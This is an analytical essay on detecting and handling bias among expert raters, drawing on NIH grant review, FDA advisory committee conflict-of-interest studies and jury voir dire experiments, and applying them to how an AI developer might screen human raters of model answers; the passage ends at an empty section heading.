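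"Weakly" accurately describes a difference of 3%. The simulation removes the effect of the relationship but leaves the committee otherwise unchanged, so it does not show what would happen if the NIH replaced these reviewers with others, who might know less about every application. The American Economic Association's summary, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), nonetheless presents the 3% as the loss from excluding closely linked researchers.

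### How much bias is too much?

In Li's theoretical model, a committee can benefit from advice it knows is biased. One reviewer recommends or rejects a proposal, and the committee decides whether to fund it. The committee wants to fund any proposal whose quality exceeds a threshold U. The reviewer gains an extra benefit B when a proposal from her own area succeeds, so she recommends any proposal from that area whose quality exceeds U − B.

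Suppose that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold is 70 and the reviewer sees quality perfectly. With a bias of 10, she recommends everything above 60. Those proposals average 80, so the committee should follow her, even though some fall below the threshold. With a bias of 50, she recommends everything above 20. Those proposals average 60, so the committee should ignore her. The limit in this example is a bias of 30. Beyond that, her recommendation is too uninformative to act on, even though she still knows just as much.

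A developer can apply the same test to a rater. An oncologist who dislikes AI advice can still give useful ratings if she scores good answers well above bad ones. If she gives every AI answer a zero, her scores don't show which answers are better, however much she knows about cancer.

### Are citations a fair measure of quality?

Li's results depend on citations as a measure of good research, which may make expertise look more valuable than it is. A paper can attract citations because its field is large or fashionable. Related reviewers are also among the scientists who cite the applicant. If they keep citing work that they and their colleagues helped to fund, their choices will look perceptive partly because they supplied some of the citations used to assess those choices.

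Citations could also exaggerate the bias. If a committee knowingly funds valuable research that earns few citations, such as work on a rare disease, and related reviewers are the ones who recognise its value, their judgment will look like favouritism in the estimates. Li acknowledges that her method works only if her measure of quality does not differ systematically from what committees are trying to maximise.

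The measure is also crude. More than three-quarters of applications had no matched citations, so it mainly reflects a minority of successful projects. Li repeated the analysis with papers from the year before the committee's meeting, with papers from the five years after it, and with different rules for matching words, and found a similar pattern. The results are therefore less likely to be an accident of the matching procedure, but the objection to using citations still stands.

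Some critics doubt that reviewers can predict much about how productive a grant will be. Researchers quoted by Lab Manager found that NIH grants with better scores were only slightly more productive than others, and they questioned whether ranking was worth the effort. If they are right, the information reviewers bring and the favouritism they show may both have only small effects on the resulting research.

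A one-off comparison of citations also leaves out how people respond to bias over time. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li points out that scientists who expect a committee to dislike their field may put less effort into their research and applications. Similarly, specialists who believe a rating panel belongs to a rival school of thought may decline to join it, which would make the panel more one-sided.

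### Money and votes on new drugs

A scientist who favours her own specialty has a milder conflict of interest than one who takes money from the company whose product she is judging. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with financial conflicts for decades. It asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs, and many of those experts have worked for drug companies, which seek out the same people.

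Pham-Kanter (2014), the largest study discussed here, examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, the odds of voting for the sponsor (the company seeking approval) were 1.49 times as high among members with ties only to the sponsor, and 4.97 times as high among members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, members of these two groups would have a 60% and an 83% chance respectively.

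FDA advisory committee members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no detectable difference in voting from members with no ties. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) reports results by type of tie. Members who owned part of the sponsor or were paid to speak for it were more likely to vote in its favour, if they had no such tie to a competitor. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and a competitor were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

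One explanation is that a doctor who works for every company in a market has little to gain from pleasing one of them. She may also be in demand because she is good at her job. But the ratio for members with ties to both sides was 1.16, and the study could have missed a bias that modest.

The votes also do not show which members were right. Companies choose their advisers and have good reason to invite doctors who already think well of a drug. This study could not assign the ties at random, unlike Murrie's experiment with forensic experts. The very large ratio for advisory boards could therefore reflect the money, opinions that advisers held before the company approached them, or their unusually good knowledge of the evidence.

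### Would excluding the conflicted members have changed the result?

A biased vote changes a recommendation only if the committee is closely divided. To test this, Lurie, Almeida and colleagues recounted votes on specific drugs at FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004, leaving out members with any conflict of interest (*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, 2006). The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and unchanged at 4. The majority did not switch sides at any meeting.

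The change in the margins is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If a committee votes 10 to 0 for a drug and the FDA removes three members, the margin falls by three even if all ten judged the evidence fairly. Many of the actual votes were unanimously in favour. When Lurie and colleagues compared individuals at the same meetings, members with ties to the sponsor were no more likely than others to support its drug, though only 11 meetings allowed that comparison. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to support the drug, against their apparent financial interest.

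At a later meeting, in 2005, a committee considered the safety of three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Votes from members with conflicts may therefore change few recommendations overall but still decide a controversial one, where the vote is close and a mistake may do a lot of harm.

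In 2007, Congress limited how often the FDA could let committee members with conflicts of interest take part. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the average expertise of members then fell sharply and that votes for approval rose, the opposite of what critics of industry influence had hoped for. Approvals may have risen because less specialised members were worse at spotting weaknesses in a company's evidence. The fall in expertise is a more useful warning than the rise in approvals, because a comparison of votes before and after a law cannot easily rule out the effects of other changes, and more approvals are not necessarily worse decisions. Congress removed the limit in 2012.

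In an earlier paper, the same two researchers tried to measure which members voted correctly (Golec and Cooper 2015, *FDA Advisory Committees*). They used the FDA's final decision as the benchmark and found that members with conflicts of interest were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with an approval. But a bias towards companies would produce the same result, since a member who votes for every drug never disagrees with an approval. The benchmark also isn't independent of the votes, because the FDA sees the committee's vote before it decides and, according to a panel reported by AJMC, generally follows the advice.

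People who study conflicts of interest can have stakes too. The institute that published Golec and Cooper's report had a lawyer from the drug company Pfizer on its board. Lurie and colleagues' study had links to Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. The chair of the group's ethics board looked at the study afterwards and decided it needed no formal review. These links don't disprove the findings, and anyone can check the calculations against the voting records.

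### How the FDA handles conflicts now

The FDA bars advisory committee members with a financial conflict from a meeting unless it grants a waiver, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office. It can grant one if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict. At 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, the FDA issued 496 invitations, excluded members 15 times and granted one waiver. That waiver went to a member who held $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, less than 5% of the member's non-property investments. The FDA granted 24 waivers for the cancer drug committee, where specialists with no industry ties may be harder to find.

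An obvious weakness of the procedure is that the FDA relies on members to declare their own interests. GAO also criticises the agency for not publishing how it decides what counts as a conflict, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether it treats similar people alike.

Screening only specialists would miss other raters who have a stake. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) observe in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the agency has paid less attention to these representatives' conflicts of interest. An AI developer that recruits patients to balance its doctors should ask both groups who pays them.

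### Which stakes justify exclusion?

The error formula gives a direct test. Suppose that a developer can replace its conflicted experts with unbiased people whose random errors have standard deviation r. Exclusion reduces the expected squared error if

b² > (r² − s²) / n.

Replacements for five of the radiologists in the earlier example would need a standard deviation below about 16.7. Careful general doctors might meet that standard, but the laypeople would not. On a panel of 50, the limit rises to about 43.6, and the laypeople qualify easily. The limit also rises with the experts' bias. If that bias were 20 points instead of 6, even five laypeople would do better than five experts.

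The case for exclusion is therefore strongest when a rater has a direct financial tie to one side of the result. Someone who owns shares in the developer, advises it or hopes for more work from it should not grade its model against a competitor's or decide whether the model passed a safety test. The FDA evidence links exclusive ties of this kind to large differences in voting. Such ties also have little to do with a radiologist's skill, so another radiologist can usually take her place. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, use a similar standard. *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, a study of their panel on genetically engineered crops, quotes their rule that a committee stays provisional until it has the expertise it needs and no member has an "avoidable conflict of interest".

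Work for several competing developers is less worrying, and specialists who rate for a living may find it hard to avoid. Based on the FDA evidence, a developer could accept such work if the rater declares it, though employers in the same industry may share an interest in a lenient safety standard.

When automation threatens an occupation, nearly everyone with the relevant knowledge has the same stake. A developer that excluded every radiologist with something to lose from automation might have no radiologists left. It would do better to split the task, as Coyne proposes, and have radiologists judge only the parts about scans and studies.

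Strong opinions are the hardest kind of stake to separate from expertise. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a National Academies chapter on FDA committees, treats "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from financial conflict. Scientists form opinions by studying a subject, and Li's reviewers favoured work in their own areas but also judged it more accurately. Excluding everyone with a firm view would remove many of the best-informed raters and could leave a panel of people who had never thought about the question. Exclusion makes sense for a rater whose verdict does not depend on what the answer says, like the oncologist who gives every AI answer a zero.

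Experts whose stake should keep them from scoring can still give the raters useful information. The FDA may let guest speakers with conflicts of interest address a committee if they acknowledge those interests, but they do not vote. Similarly, a radiologist who owns shares in a software company could point out that an answer misreports a study, and the raters could check the study before scoring the answer. She may still influence them by choosing which errors to mention, so the developer should also hear from someone who would gain from pointing out the errors she leaves out.

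## Does asking people about their biases identify the biased ones?

Asking people whether they can be fair does little to identify those who can't. Questions about specific facts and opinions work better, though probably less well than the published figures suggest. Most of the evidence comes from American courts, which question prospective jurors before a trial. This questioning, called voir dire, is supposed to detect bias, remove the people who have it, and persuade everyone else to set their opinions aside.

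### The magic question

When a prospective juror admits to some feeling about a case, the standard practice is to ask whether she can put it aside and be fair and impartial. Robertson, Yokum and Palmer write in *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias*, their 2019 report of experiments, that some call this "the magic question" because a juror who says yes is very unlikely to be dismissed for cause.

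People readily say they can be impartial. *Fair Juries* (Diamond and Hans, 2023) describes a survey before the trial of John Walker Lindh, an American whom US forces captured in Afghanistan. Three-quarters of respondents said they could be impartial jurors. One of them promised to be "more than fair" but also said that Lindh was probably a traitor and that acquitting him would be very unacceptable, since "he is guilty of something".

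To correct a bias, a person has to notice that something has affected her judgment, want to correct for it, know which way and how far it has pushed her, and be able to adjust her answer. A radiologist with shares in a software company may notice their influence and want to correct for it, but misjudge its size. If the shares add two points to her score for an answer and she deducts ten to be safe, she ends up biased against the company.

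The fourth step can fail because of memory. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Bakhshay, Daftary-Kapur and colleagues, 2021), a submission by seven psychologists to the US Supreme Court, describes studies in which mock jurors confidently remembered information from news reports as trial evidence. They could not have disregarded the news, because they no longer knew which facts came from it.

Robertson and colleagues tested whether people can predict their own impartiality. Half of their mock jurors read a very negative article about the defendant in a medical malpractice case, and the other half read an irrelevant article. All of them then answered questions about their impartiality, based on Supreme Court guidance, and watched a 32-minute video of the trial. Each juror decided alone whether the defendant had been negligent and, if so, how much to award for pain and suffering. The researchers then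 excluded everyone who had admitted bias, as a judge might have done, and checked whether the article still made a difference.

The damning article influenced both verdicts and awards. The vast majority of participants had denied any bias. Those who read the damning article were no more likely to admit bias than those who read the irrelevant one, and people who admitted bias were no more likely than others to find against the defendant.

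Older experiments had similar results. In 1975, Stanley Sue and colleagues gave about 150 mock jurors either neutral or negative publicity about a case and excused those who said they could not be impartial. Among the remaining jurors, 53% of those who had read negative publicity voted to convict, compared with 23% of those who had read neutral publicity, as Bakhshay and colleagues recount. Dexter, Cutler and Moran reported in 1992 that mock jurors who promised to disregard publicity still showed bias in their decisions, according to The Jury Expert's *The Ubiquitous Practice of Prehabilitation Leads Prospective Jurors to Conceal Their Biases* (2014).

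The finding that bias survived the screen is more secure than the finding that admissions of bias meant nothing, because when few people admit bias, a moderate difference between them and everyone else is easy to miss. Having few admissions also limits how much the screen could have achieved. Suppose that 60% of people who read a damning article find against the defendant, compared with 40% of those who don't. If 10% of the readers admit bias, and all of them would have found against the defendant, removing them lowers the 60% only to about 56%, which leaves most of the gap.

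### When does removing people help?

Removal helps only if biased people are more likely than unbiased people to admit bias. Let B be the share of applicants who are biased, h the share of biased applicants who admit it, and u the share of unbiased applicants who wrongly say that they are biased. After the developer removes everyone who admits bias, the biased share of those who remain is

B(1 − h) / [B(1 − h) + (1 − B)(1 − u)].

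If h equals u, the biased share after screening is still B, and the developer has lost applicants without reducing it. If 30% of applicants are biased, and 20% of the biased and 5% of the unbiased say they are biased, screening lowers the biased share only to about 27%. If 60% of the biased applicants said so, it would fall to about 15%.

Robertson and colleagues tried to get more admissions by asking participants whether other jurors who had read the same article would judge the case only on the evidence. People tend to see bias in others but not in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. The review *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports it in fields including medicine, hiring and law.

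Participants readily agreed that the article would bias others but insisted that it had not biased them. People who had read the irrelevant article also attributed bias to others more readily than to themselves, so asking about others flagged more unbiased people too. The researchers could not confirm that it separated the biased from the unbiased any better than asking people about themselves. Suppose 30% of applicants are biased, and a developer excludes 90% of the biased applicants and 80% of the unbiased ones based on their answers. The biased share would fall to 18%, but the developer would lose 83% of its applicants.

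Courts nonetheless rely heavily on what jurors say about themselves. In a study of real trials by Hannaford-Agor and Waters, described in Plaintiff Magazine, jurors' assessments of their own bias were the best predictor of whether judges removed them for cause. Jurors whose answers had suggested a possible bias were 71% less likely to be removed if they said they could be fair. Diamond and Hans report that when Rose and Diamond gave judges written scenarios, the judges were swayed more by a juror who said "I would be fair" than by one who said "I'm pretty sure I could be fair". This favours people who have never doubted their own fairness over people who have thought about it. Diamond and Hans add that judges don't want to tell a juror that they don't believe her.

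### Asking about specific opinions

An alternative is to ask people what they think and let someone else judge how those views might affect them. *An Empirical Examination of Civil Voir Dire* (Campbell, Salerno and colleagues, 2020) and *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation* (Salerno, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches. The second paper reports on 2,041 paid online workers, each of whom judged one of three civil cases: an insurer accused of bad faith, a claim for wrongful birth, or a missed diagnosis. The first paper used the same three cases and came from largely the same team, so the two should count as one body of evidence.

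The researchers randomly assigned participants to answer no questions, a minimal set or an extended set beforehand. The minimal set covered their background, their experience of the legal system and whether they considered themselves biased. The extended set asked for their opinions on topics such as lawsuits, fraudulent claims and compensation for pain and suffering.

The minimal answers explained 0.6% of the variation in verdicts and 2% in awards, while the extended answers explained 20% and 19%, according to Holland & Hart's *Treat Truncated Voir Dire as Useless*, a trial consultant's summary of the 2020 paper. Demographic traits predicted almost nothing, with odd exceptions such as higher awards from widowers. As in the earlier experiment, few people admitted to being biased, and those who did were no more biased than the rest.

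A figure of 20% is high for research of this kind but still allows many mistakes. Suppose it is the square of the correlation between a juror's score, based on her answers, and her underlying leaning, and that both follow a bell curve. A lawyer who guessed each juror's leaning from whether her score was above or below average would then be right about 65% of the time. With the minimal questions, the lawyer would be right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

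Some of the opinions seem to have caused bias, not just a reasonable difference in values. In a review for Jotwell, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom notes that people who opposed compensation for pain and suffering were more than twice as likely to favour the defendant. Their view might justify a lower award, but it has no bearing on whether the defendant was at fault.

The extended questions also flagged 42% of participants as candidates for exclusion, compared with under 2% for the minimal questions, according to notes for the podcast The Fred Files. Jotwell reports that the flagged people awarded $852,932 less on average than respondents generally. If "respondents generally" means the whole sample, removing the flagged 42% would raise the average award by about $618,000 (0.42 × 852,932 / 0.58). A screen based on opinions can therefore change outcomes a great deal, but the size of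 the change does not show which average is closer to a fair award or how many of the flagged people would have followed the law.

Diamond and Hans accept that such questions may make a jury's opinions less diverse, but they consider this loss necessary. The loss would often be greater for an AI developer, which may have few qualified specialists to choose from.

### Why the prediction would shrink

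The 20% probably overstates how well the same questions would work on new people. To produce such a figure, a statistician looks for the combination of answers that best fits verdicts the participants have already given. The best fit takes advantage of coincidences. If n people answer k questions that have nothing to do with their verdicts, the answers will still appear to explain, on average,

k / (n − 1)

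of the variation. Twenty irrelevant questions put to 200 people will seem to explain 10% of it.

Now suppose that 20 sensible questions explain 20% of the variation among 200 people. After a standard correction for coincidence, that falls to about 11%. The fitted equation would explain only about 6% in a new group, because coincidences in the old group have distorted the weight it gives to each answer. With five questions and 2,000 people, the loss would be negligible. The extended questionnaire also has an unfair advantage over the minimal one if it contains more questions. A developer can guard against these problems by working out the weights on one group of raters and testing them on another before excluding anyone.

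Such a test would still not address every difference between an experiment and a real screen. The participants gave their opinions before judging the case in the same experiment, and someone who has just called most lawsuits fraudulent may want her verdict to match. They also had nothing to lose by answering honestly, whereas an applicant who thinks her opinion will disqualify her may report a different one.

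### Getting people to say more

Small changes in wording can lead many more people to admit doubts about their impartiality. In a telephone survey about a well-publicised murder case in Kentucky, researchers randomly varied the statements they read to 311 people who knew of the case (The Jury Expert's *Part I* (2015)). Of those who heard that they "would be able to put aside" their opinions, 21% expressed doubt, compared with 52% of those who heard that they "might have some trouble" doing so. Only 16% expressed doubt when the wording was "could easily", although the researchers had expected that version to make doubts easier to admit.

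The answers don't support the researchers' conclusion that about a third of prospective jurors would misrepresent themselves when asked in the usual way, because a person can have some trouble with a task and still be able to do it. People also tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out. Agreeing meant denying bias in the first version and admitting it in the second, so this tendency alone would have widened the gap.

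In another of their results, only 4% doubted that they could assume the defendant was "innocent until proven guilty beyond a reasonable doubt", but 22% doubted that they could assume he was "not guilty". Agreeableness can't explain the difference, because people had to disagree to express doubt in both cases. The familiar legal phrase may prompt an automatic yes. Some respondents may also have been willing to follow the legal rule while privately thinking that he did it.

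A judge's opening remarks can also affect how people answer. In another Kentucky murder case, 57% of 400 people in a telephone survey said they believed the defendant was guilty, but only 22% of 44 prospective jurors said so when the judge and lawyers later interviewed them individually. The judge had begun each interview by talking about the duty to presume innocence. The Jury Expert calls this practice "prehabilitation", an attempt to correct bias before anyone has had a chance to admit it. All 11 judges in a sample of highly publicised cases did it, as did some of the defence lawyers, whose clients had the most to lose from hidden bias.

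About ten people out of 44 is a small number, and people weren't randomly assigned to the survey or the courtroom. A mock voir dire with actors gives better evidence. Participants admitted more bias against the defendant when the judge said there were no right or wrong answers and asked only for honesty. The court's attempt to persuade people to be fair therefore makes it harder to identify those who are biased.

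Subtle differences in how judges word their questions can also make bias easier or harder to admit. Holland & Hart's *Are Judges Making it Harder or Easier for Jurors to Admit Bias?* summarises a study by Clayman and Fox of more than 100 exchanges between judges and prospective jurors. The judges often attributed bias to circumstances, asking whether an experience had "affected your ability" to be fair, which makes it less shameful to admit. But they also implied that bias was slight or unlikely, for example by asking about "any" difficulty instead of "some".

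Jurors are more candid when the person asking has less authority over them. In an experiment published by Susan Jones in 1987, people changed their answers to match what they thought the questioner wanted to hear almost twice as much when a judge asked the questions as when a lawyer did, according to Law360's *Innovating for Wise Juries*. An AI developer that decides who gets paid is in a similar position to the judge. Applicants might tell an independent organisation more, especially if it promised to share only what affected their assignments.

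These studies mostly counted admissions without checking whether the people who made them later judged unfairly. In the formula above, a better question might raise h, u or both. The evidence is clearer when people reveal facts. Gregory Mize, a trial judge in Washington, DC, used to question panels of about 60 people together and interview only those who answered yes to something. He then began interviewing the silent ones as well. In civil trials, 44 of 427 silent people had something legally significant to tell him. In 27 of 30 criminal trials, his expanded questioning led to between one and four people being removed for cause.

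One silent person in a car-accident case had been in an accident the month before and still had a sore back. Another told Mize, "I'm the defendant's fiancée." The judge could act on these facts without either person having to diagnose a hidden bias. Mize had no comparison group, so his results don't show whether the privacy, the second chance to answer or the direct request made the difference. Privacy probably helped, because most courts question jurors in public, and a quarter of the jurors Rose interviewed considered some of their voir dire questions too private.

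### Does urging people to be fair work?

Lawyers call it rehabilitation when a judge tries to talk a juror out of an admitted bias. Salerno and colleagues showed some participants a short video in which a judge told them they might have views that could bias them, then asked whether they could put these aside and apply the law. The video did not reduce the influence of participants' opinions on their decisions, but it made them more likely to say afterwards that they had been unbiased.

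Many US courts now also teach jurors about implicit bias, which affects people's judgments without their awareness. In *The effects of implicit bias interventions on mock jurors’ civil trial decisions*, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,016 white participants to watch an educational video, a video of a judge giving instructions about bias, or neither. Each then decided a civil case brought by either a Black or a white plaintiff.

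The educational video had no detectable effect on verdicts. Participants who heard the judge's instructions were 1.65 times as likely to decide in favour of a Black plaintiff, according to *White Participants’ Perceptions of Implicit Bias Interventions in U.S. Courts* (2025), a companion paper by the same team. The instructions did not affect verdicts for white plaintiffs. Neither video weakened the link between prejudice and verdicts, so more prejudiced participants were still harder on Black plaintiffs than less prejudiced ones.

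The instructions seem to have raised the average without reducing the influence of prejudice. That might still help a Black plaintiff in a real trial. But participants with no bias to correct may have adjusted their verdicts too, and the researchers acknowledge that people may only have wanted to appear unprejudiced. A developer that warned raters not to mark down AI writing could likewise get higher scores for it from all raters, with the same gap between those who dislike AI writing and those who don't.

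The companion paper describes an earlier test in which a video about implicit bias failed to reduce the effect of pretrial publicity. Several others, on criminal cases, found no bias against Black defendants in the first place, so they could not show whether a remedy would work. Wording may also matter, since in another experiment messages telling people that they must control their prejudice led them to express more of it.

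### How far can mock trials be trusted?

Mock jurors' decisions have no legal consequences, so participants may take less care than real jurors would. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that real jurors might judge their own bias better, or might feel even more pressure to give the respectable answer. Mock jurors in these experiments also decided alone, while real juries deliberate, but deliberation does not reliably solve the problem. In a 2021 study that Bakhshay and colleagues describe, mock jurors who brought facts from news reports into deliberations were corrected less than half the time, and people who had seen slanted coverage influenced juries whose other members had seen none.

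Some of this artificiality is an advantage for a developer, because Salerno's participants were paid online workers who read a text and judged it alone, which is much closer to rating a chatbot's answers than to sitting on a jury. A bigger problem for the comparison is that Robertson and colleagues created the bias with an article participants had only just read, whereas a radiologist has known for years whether she owns shares or fears for her job. She can report those interests, though she may be no better than the participants at estimating how far they tilt her ratings.

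Several of the researchers have a stake in how juries are selected. Robertson and Yokum co-founded a company that sells analysis to litigants, the wording study's lead author works as a jury consultant, and Campbell has been a trial lawyer. Longer and more searching jury selection would probably benefit all these businesses. Random assignment protects the comparisons within their experiments, but not the recommendations they base on those comparisons.

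### A questionnaire for raters

The jury research suggests asking raters for facts and opinions, and having someone else decide what their responses imply. The example questions below are for radiologists who will rate answers about X-ray software.

| Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|
| Do you have any conflicts of interest? | Which companies on this list have paid you in the past three years? |
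| Could your finances affect your judgment? | In which of these companies do you own shares? |
| Are you biased against AI? | When should a hospital let software clear a chest X-ray without a doctor's check: never, in a few cases, in most cases or always? |
| Will you stay objective about your own profession? | What would change in your job if hospitals adopted this software? |
| Impartiality is essential here. Can you put your opinions aside? | How difficult would it be to prefer an accurate answer that recommends employing fewer radiologists, from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very difficult)? |

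The questions about payments and shares have factual answers, which the developer can sometimes check. They also work when the client's name is secret, as it was for Katya. A list of twenty companies, including the client, would let a rater declare an interest without learning which company was the client.

A rater's answer about unsupervised software reveals an opinion, which may not be a bias. A radiologist who says "never" may know of dangers that others have missed. The developer should record her answer, include people who disagree with her on the panel, and then check whether such opinions predict how people rate. The question about difficulty will probably produce more admissions than the one beside it, but nobody has shown that they would come from the biased raters. The developer has good reason to talk to a rater who gives a high number, but should not reject her for it.

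It may also be useful to ask each radiologist what could lead others to misjudge the answers. Because people easily find bias in others, the replies would help a developer list the biases to look for. A reply should not count against the radiologist who gives it.

The introduction needs as much care as the questions. Telling applicants that there are no right or wrong answers would be dishonest if some answers would get them rejected. A developer could instead say that having an interest doesn't automatically rule anyone out and that the answers help to decide who rates what. This has to be true, and applicants will soon tell each other if it isn't.

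Paid raters and jurors have different reasons to lie about their biases. Courts summon people who may not want to serve, and pay them an average of $16.61 for the first day, according to Diamond and Hans. Some exaggerate their biases to avoid serving. Raters apply for the work, and an attorney who hopes to earn $400 an hour has good reason to hide a conflict of interest. Raters can also talk to each other online and learn which answers get people hired, so a questionnaire may become less informative the longer a developer uses it.

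Developers have some advantages over courts. A judge usually has to decide before the trial whether to seat a juror, based on a short conversation. A developer can ask raters about their stakes again whenever the subject changes, move a conflicted rater to another task without dismissing her, and compare raters' answers with their ratings.

It is still uncertain how honestly paid raters would answer these questions, but a developer could test this cheaply. It could tell a random half of its applicants, truthfully, that their answers will affect which tasks they get, and tell the other half that only researchers will see their answers. If far fewer people in the first group declared payments or shares, the developer could use the difference to estimate how many conflicts its ordinary questionnaire misses.

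## Does selecting jurors by profile, or letting lawyers strike them, make juries fairer?

A lawyer who doubts what prospective jurors say about their own fairness can try to predict their leanings from other facts about them. Scientific jury selection does this with surveys and statistics. It may give the side that uses it a modest advantage, but nobody has shown that it makes juries fairer, and its users usually want a jury that favours their client rather than a fairer one. Peremptory strikes let lawyers act on such predictions by removing jurors without giving a reason. The best evidence about these strikes comes from Arizona, which abolished them in 2022. Hispanic defendants' conviction rate then fell relative to other defendants'.

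### Building a profile of the ideal juror

Social scientists developed the method to help defendants in American political trials. Fukurai, Butler and Krooth list the 1968 trial of the Black Panther Huey Newton among the early cases. The best known is the 1972 trial of the Harrisburg Seven, anti-war activists accused of plotting to kidnap Henry Kissinger. Jay Schulman and Richard Christie, two of the researchers who helped their defence, later advised the defence of American Indian Movement leaders tried over the occupation of Wounded Knee in South Dakota. MPR's *Jay Schulman and Richard Christie on Wounded Knee trial jury selection* (1974) covers the defence's statewide survey and the trial's move to Minnesota because of pervasive prejudice against Native Americans.

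In *The Uses of Social Science in Trials with Political and Racial Overtones*, McConahay, Mullin and Frederick explain how they helped choose the jury for Joan Little's trial in 1975. North Carolina had charged Little, a young Black prisoner, with murdering her white jailer, and much of the case depended on whether she had killed him in self-defence.

The researchers first surveyed a random sample of people in the county where the trial would take place. They asked for opinions on Little's guilt and for details such as age, race, politics and religion. A computer program then divided the respondents into groups with similar opinions, such as young Democrats with a college education. Within each group, the researchers fitted an equation that used further traits to predict how willing a person would be, before hearing any evidence, to find Little not guilty. These traits could differ between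 groups, with income mattering in one and choice of magazines in another. The survey and model cost about $35,000.

Prospective jurors had received a background questionnaire with their summons, so the team could score them without relying on what they said about the case. The team could also estimate how many favourable people were still to come, so it could risk turning down promising candidates early.

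In the courtroom, observers rated each person's body language and authoritarianism, meaning deference to authority combined with hostility towards people who break social conventions. McConahay and colleagues also considered the lawyers' instincts, Little's own feelings and the impressions of a psychic, whom they valued partly for the publicity. On a scale from 0 to 30, the people interviewed averaged 21.0 for authoritarianism, and the twelve jurors who decided the case averaged 13.0. McConahay and colleagues report that the average American scores about 20, so they had seated a jury much less authoritarian than the community, although they argue that it was not particularly biased, because 15 was the scale's neutral point.

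The team hardly needed its peremptory strikes. It had used only one of its 14 by the time it came to choose the twelfth juror, while the prosecution had used eight of its nine. Once the team had decided against someone, its lawyers asked questions designed to produce a reason to remove that person for cause, such as an admission that they would hold it against Little if she did not testify. That is a legitimate reason, but a lawyer who presses only the people with unfavourable profiles will leave equally unsuitable people on the jury if they favour the lawyer's side.

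### Why acquittals prove little

The jury acquitted Little after 78 minutes. The judge called the prosecution's case one of the weakest he had seen in more than twenty years, so another jury might also have acquitted her. McConahay and colleagues gave more credit to an earlier use of their surveys, which had persuaded a judge to move the trial. In Little's home county, 38% of respondents did not believe she had acted in self-defence, compared with 18% in a more urban county that the defence proposed. The judge moved the trial to a different county in the same urban region.

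McConahay and colleagues also cite fifteen trials in which defence teams used these methods and the juries either acquitted or could not agree. If each trial had a 50% chance of ending in a conviction, the probability of fifteen without one would be

0.5¹⁵ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. However, 50% is a guess. Political prosecutions could be unusually weak, and these defendants attracted committed lawyers and volunteers. If each trial had a 90% chance of ending without a conviction whoever chose the jury, fifteen in a row would happen about 21% of the time. The fifteen were also simply the trials that the researchers knew about, and people are more likely to hear of a new method's successes.

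Even if the experts did help, the jurors' traits may not have been the reason. McConahay and colleagues suggest that having experts on their side could make lawyers more confident and diligent. Jurors who know that experts chose them for their fairness may feel a bond with the defence, or with each other.

To separate these explanations, they proposed randomly assigning 45 trials to three conditions. Experts would choose the jurors in fifteen trials, endorse whatever choices the lawyers made in another fifteen, and take no part in the other fifteen. If the experts' choices led to no better results than their endorsements, the profile would add nothing. But the experiment would have been too small to detect a modest benefit, because raising the acquittal rate from 50% to 60% would add only one or two acquittals in fifteen trials.

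Later reviewers still lacked good evidence on whether scientific jury selection works. Diamond (1990), in *Scientific Jury Selection*, credited the method with modest success and with making lawyers and their clients more confident. She noted that nobody had found a profile of a good juror for either side that worked across cases, or a way to predict which cases would suit the method. Lieberman (2011), in *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*, concluded that it may have some use but that flaws in the research prevented a clear answer.

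### How much does the jury's make-up matter?

Choosing jurors can affect verdicts only to the extent that verdicts depend on who the jurors are. *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, and Attorney Preferences* (Lehmann and Smith, 2013) used questionnaires from jurors, judges and lawyers in felony trials in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, DC, to compare the effect of jurors' education, income, age, religiousness, sex and race with the effect of the case itself, as the judge saw it.

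| Share of the explained variation in verdicts | Convictions | Acquittals |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors' traits | 39% | 33% |
| Judge's view of the case's strength and complexity | 43% | 44% |

These are shares of the variation that the statistical model could explain, not of all the variation in verdicts. They probably exaggerate the importance of jurors' traits, because the model fitted nine measures of the jury's make-up, along with many other variables, to only 93 trials. In a sample that small, a trait can look important by chance, and Lehmann and Smith dismiss one of their own estimates about race for this reason.

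Lehmann and Smith's result for income is similarly unstable. A jury whose members earned $10,000 more on average acquitted on 13%, 30% or 47% fewer charges, depending on which other variables the model included. They report the largest figure as 64% because they used an approximation that overstates big changes. But among jurors who heard the same case, those who earned $10,000 more rated the evidence only 0.03 points more in the prosecution's favour on a seven-point scale. Jury discussion might amplify such a small difference, but it is hard to see how it could halve the number of acquittals.

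Lawyers also misjudge which jurors will help them. When jurors had higher incomes, prosecutors in the study were more satisfied with jury selection and defence lawyers were less satisfied, which fits the income results. But defence lawyers preferred juries with more women, even though women tended, if anything, to lean slightly towards the prosecution before deliberating. Answers to specific questions about a juror's opinions predict verdicts much better than traits like income and gender.

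### Do strikes remove the extremes?

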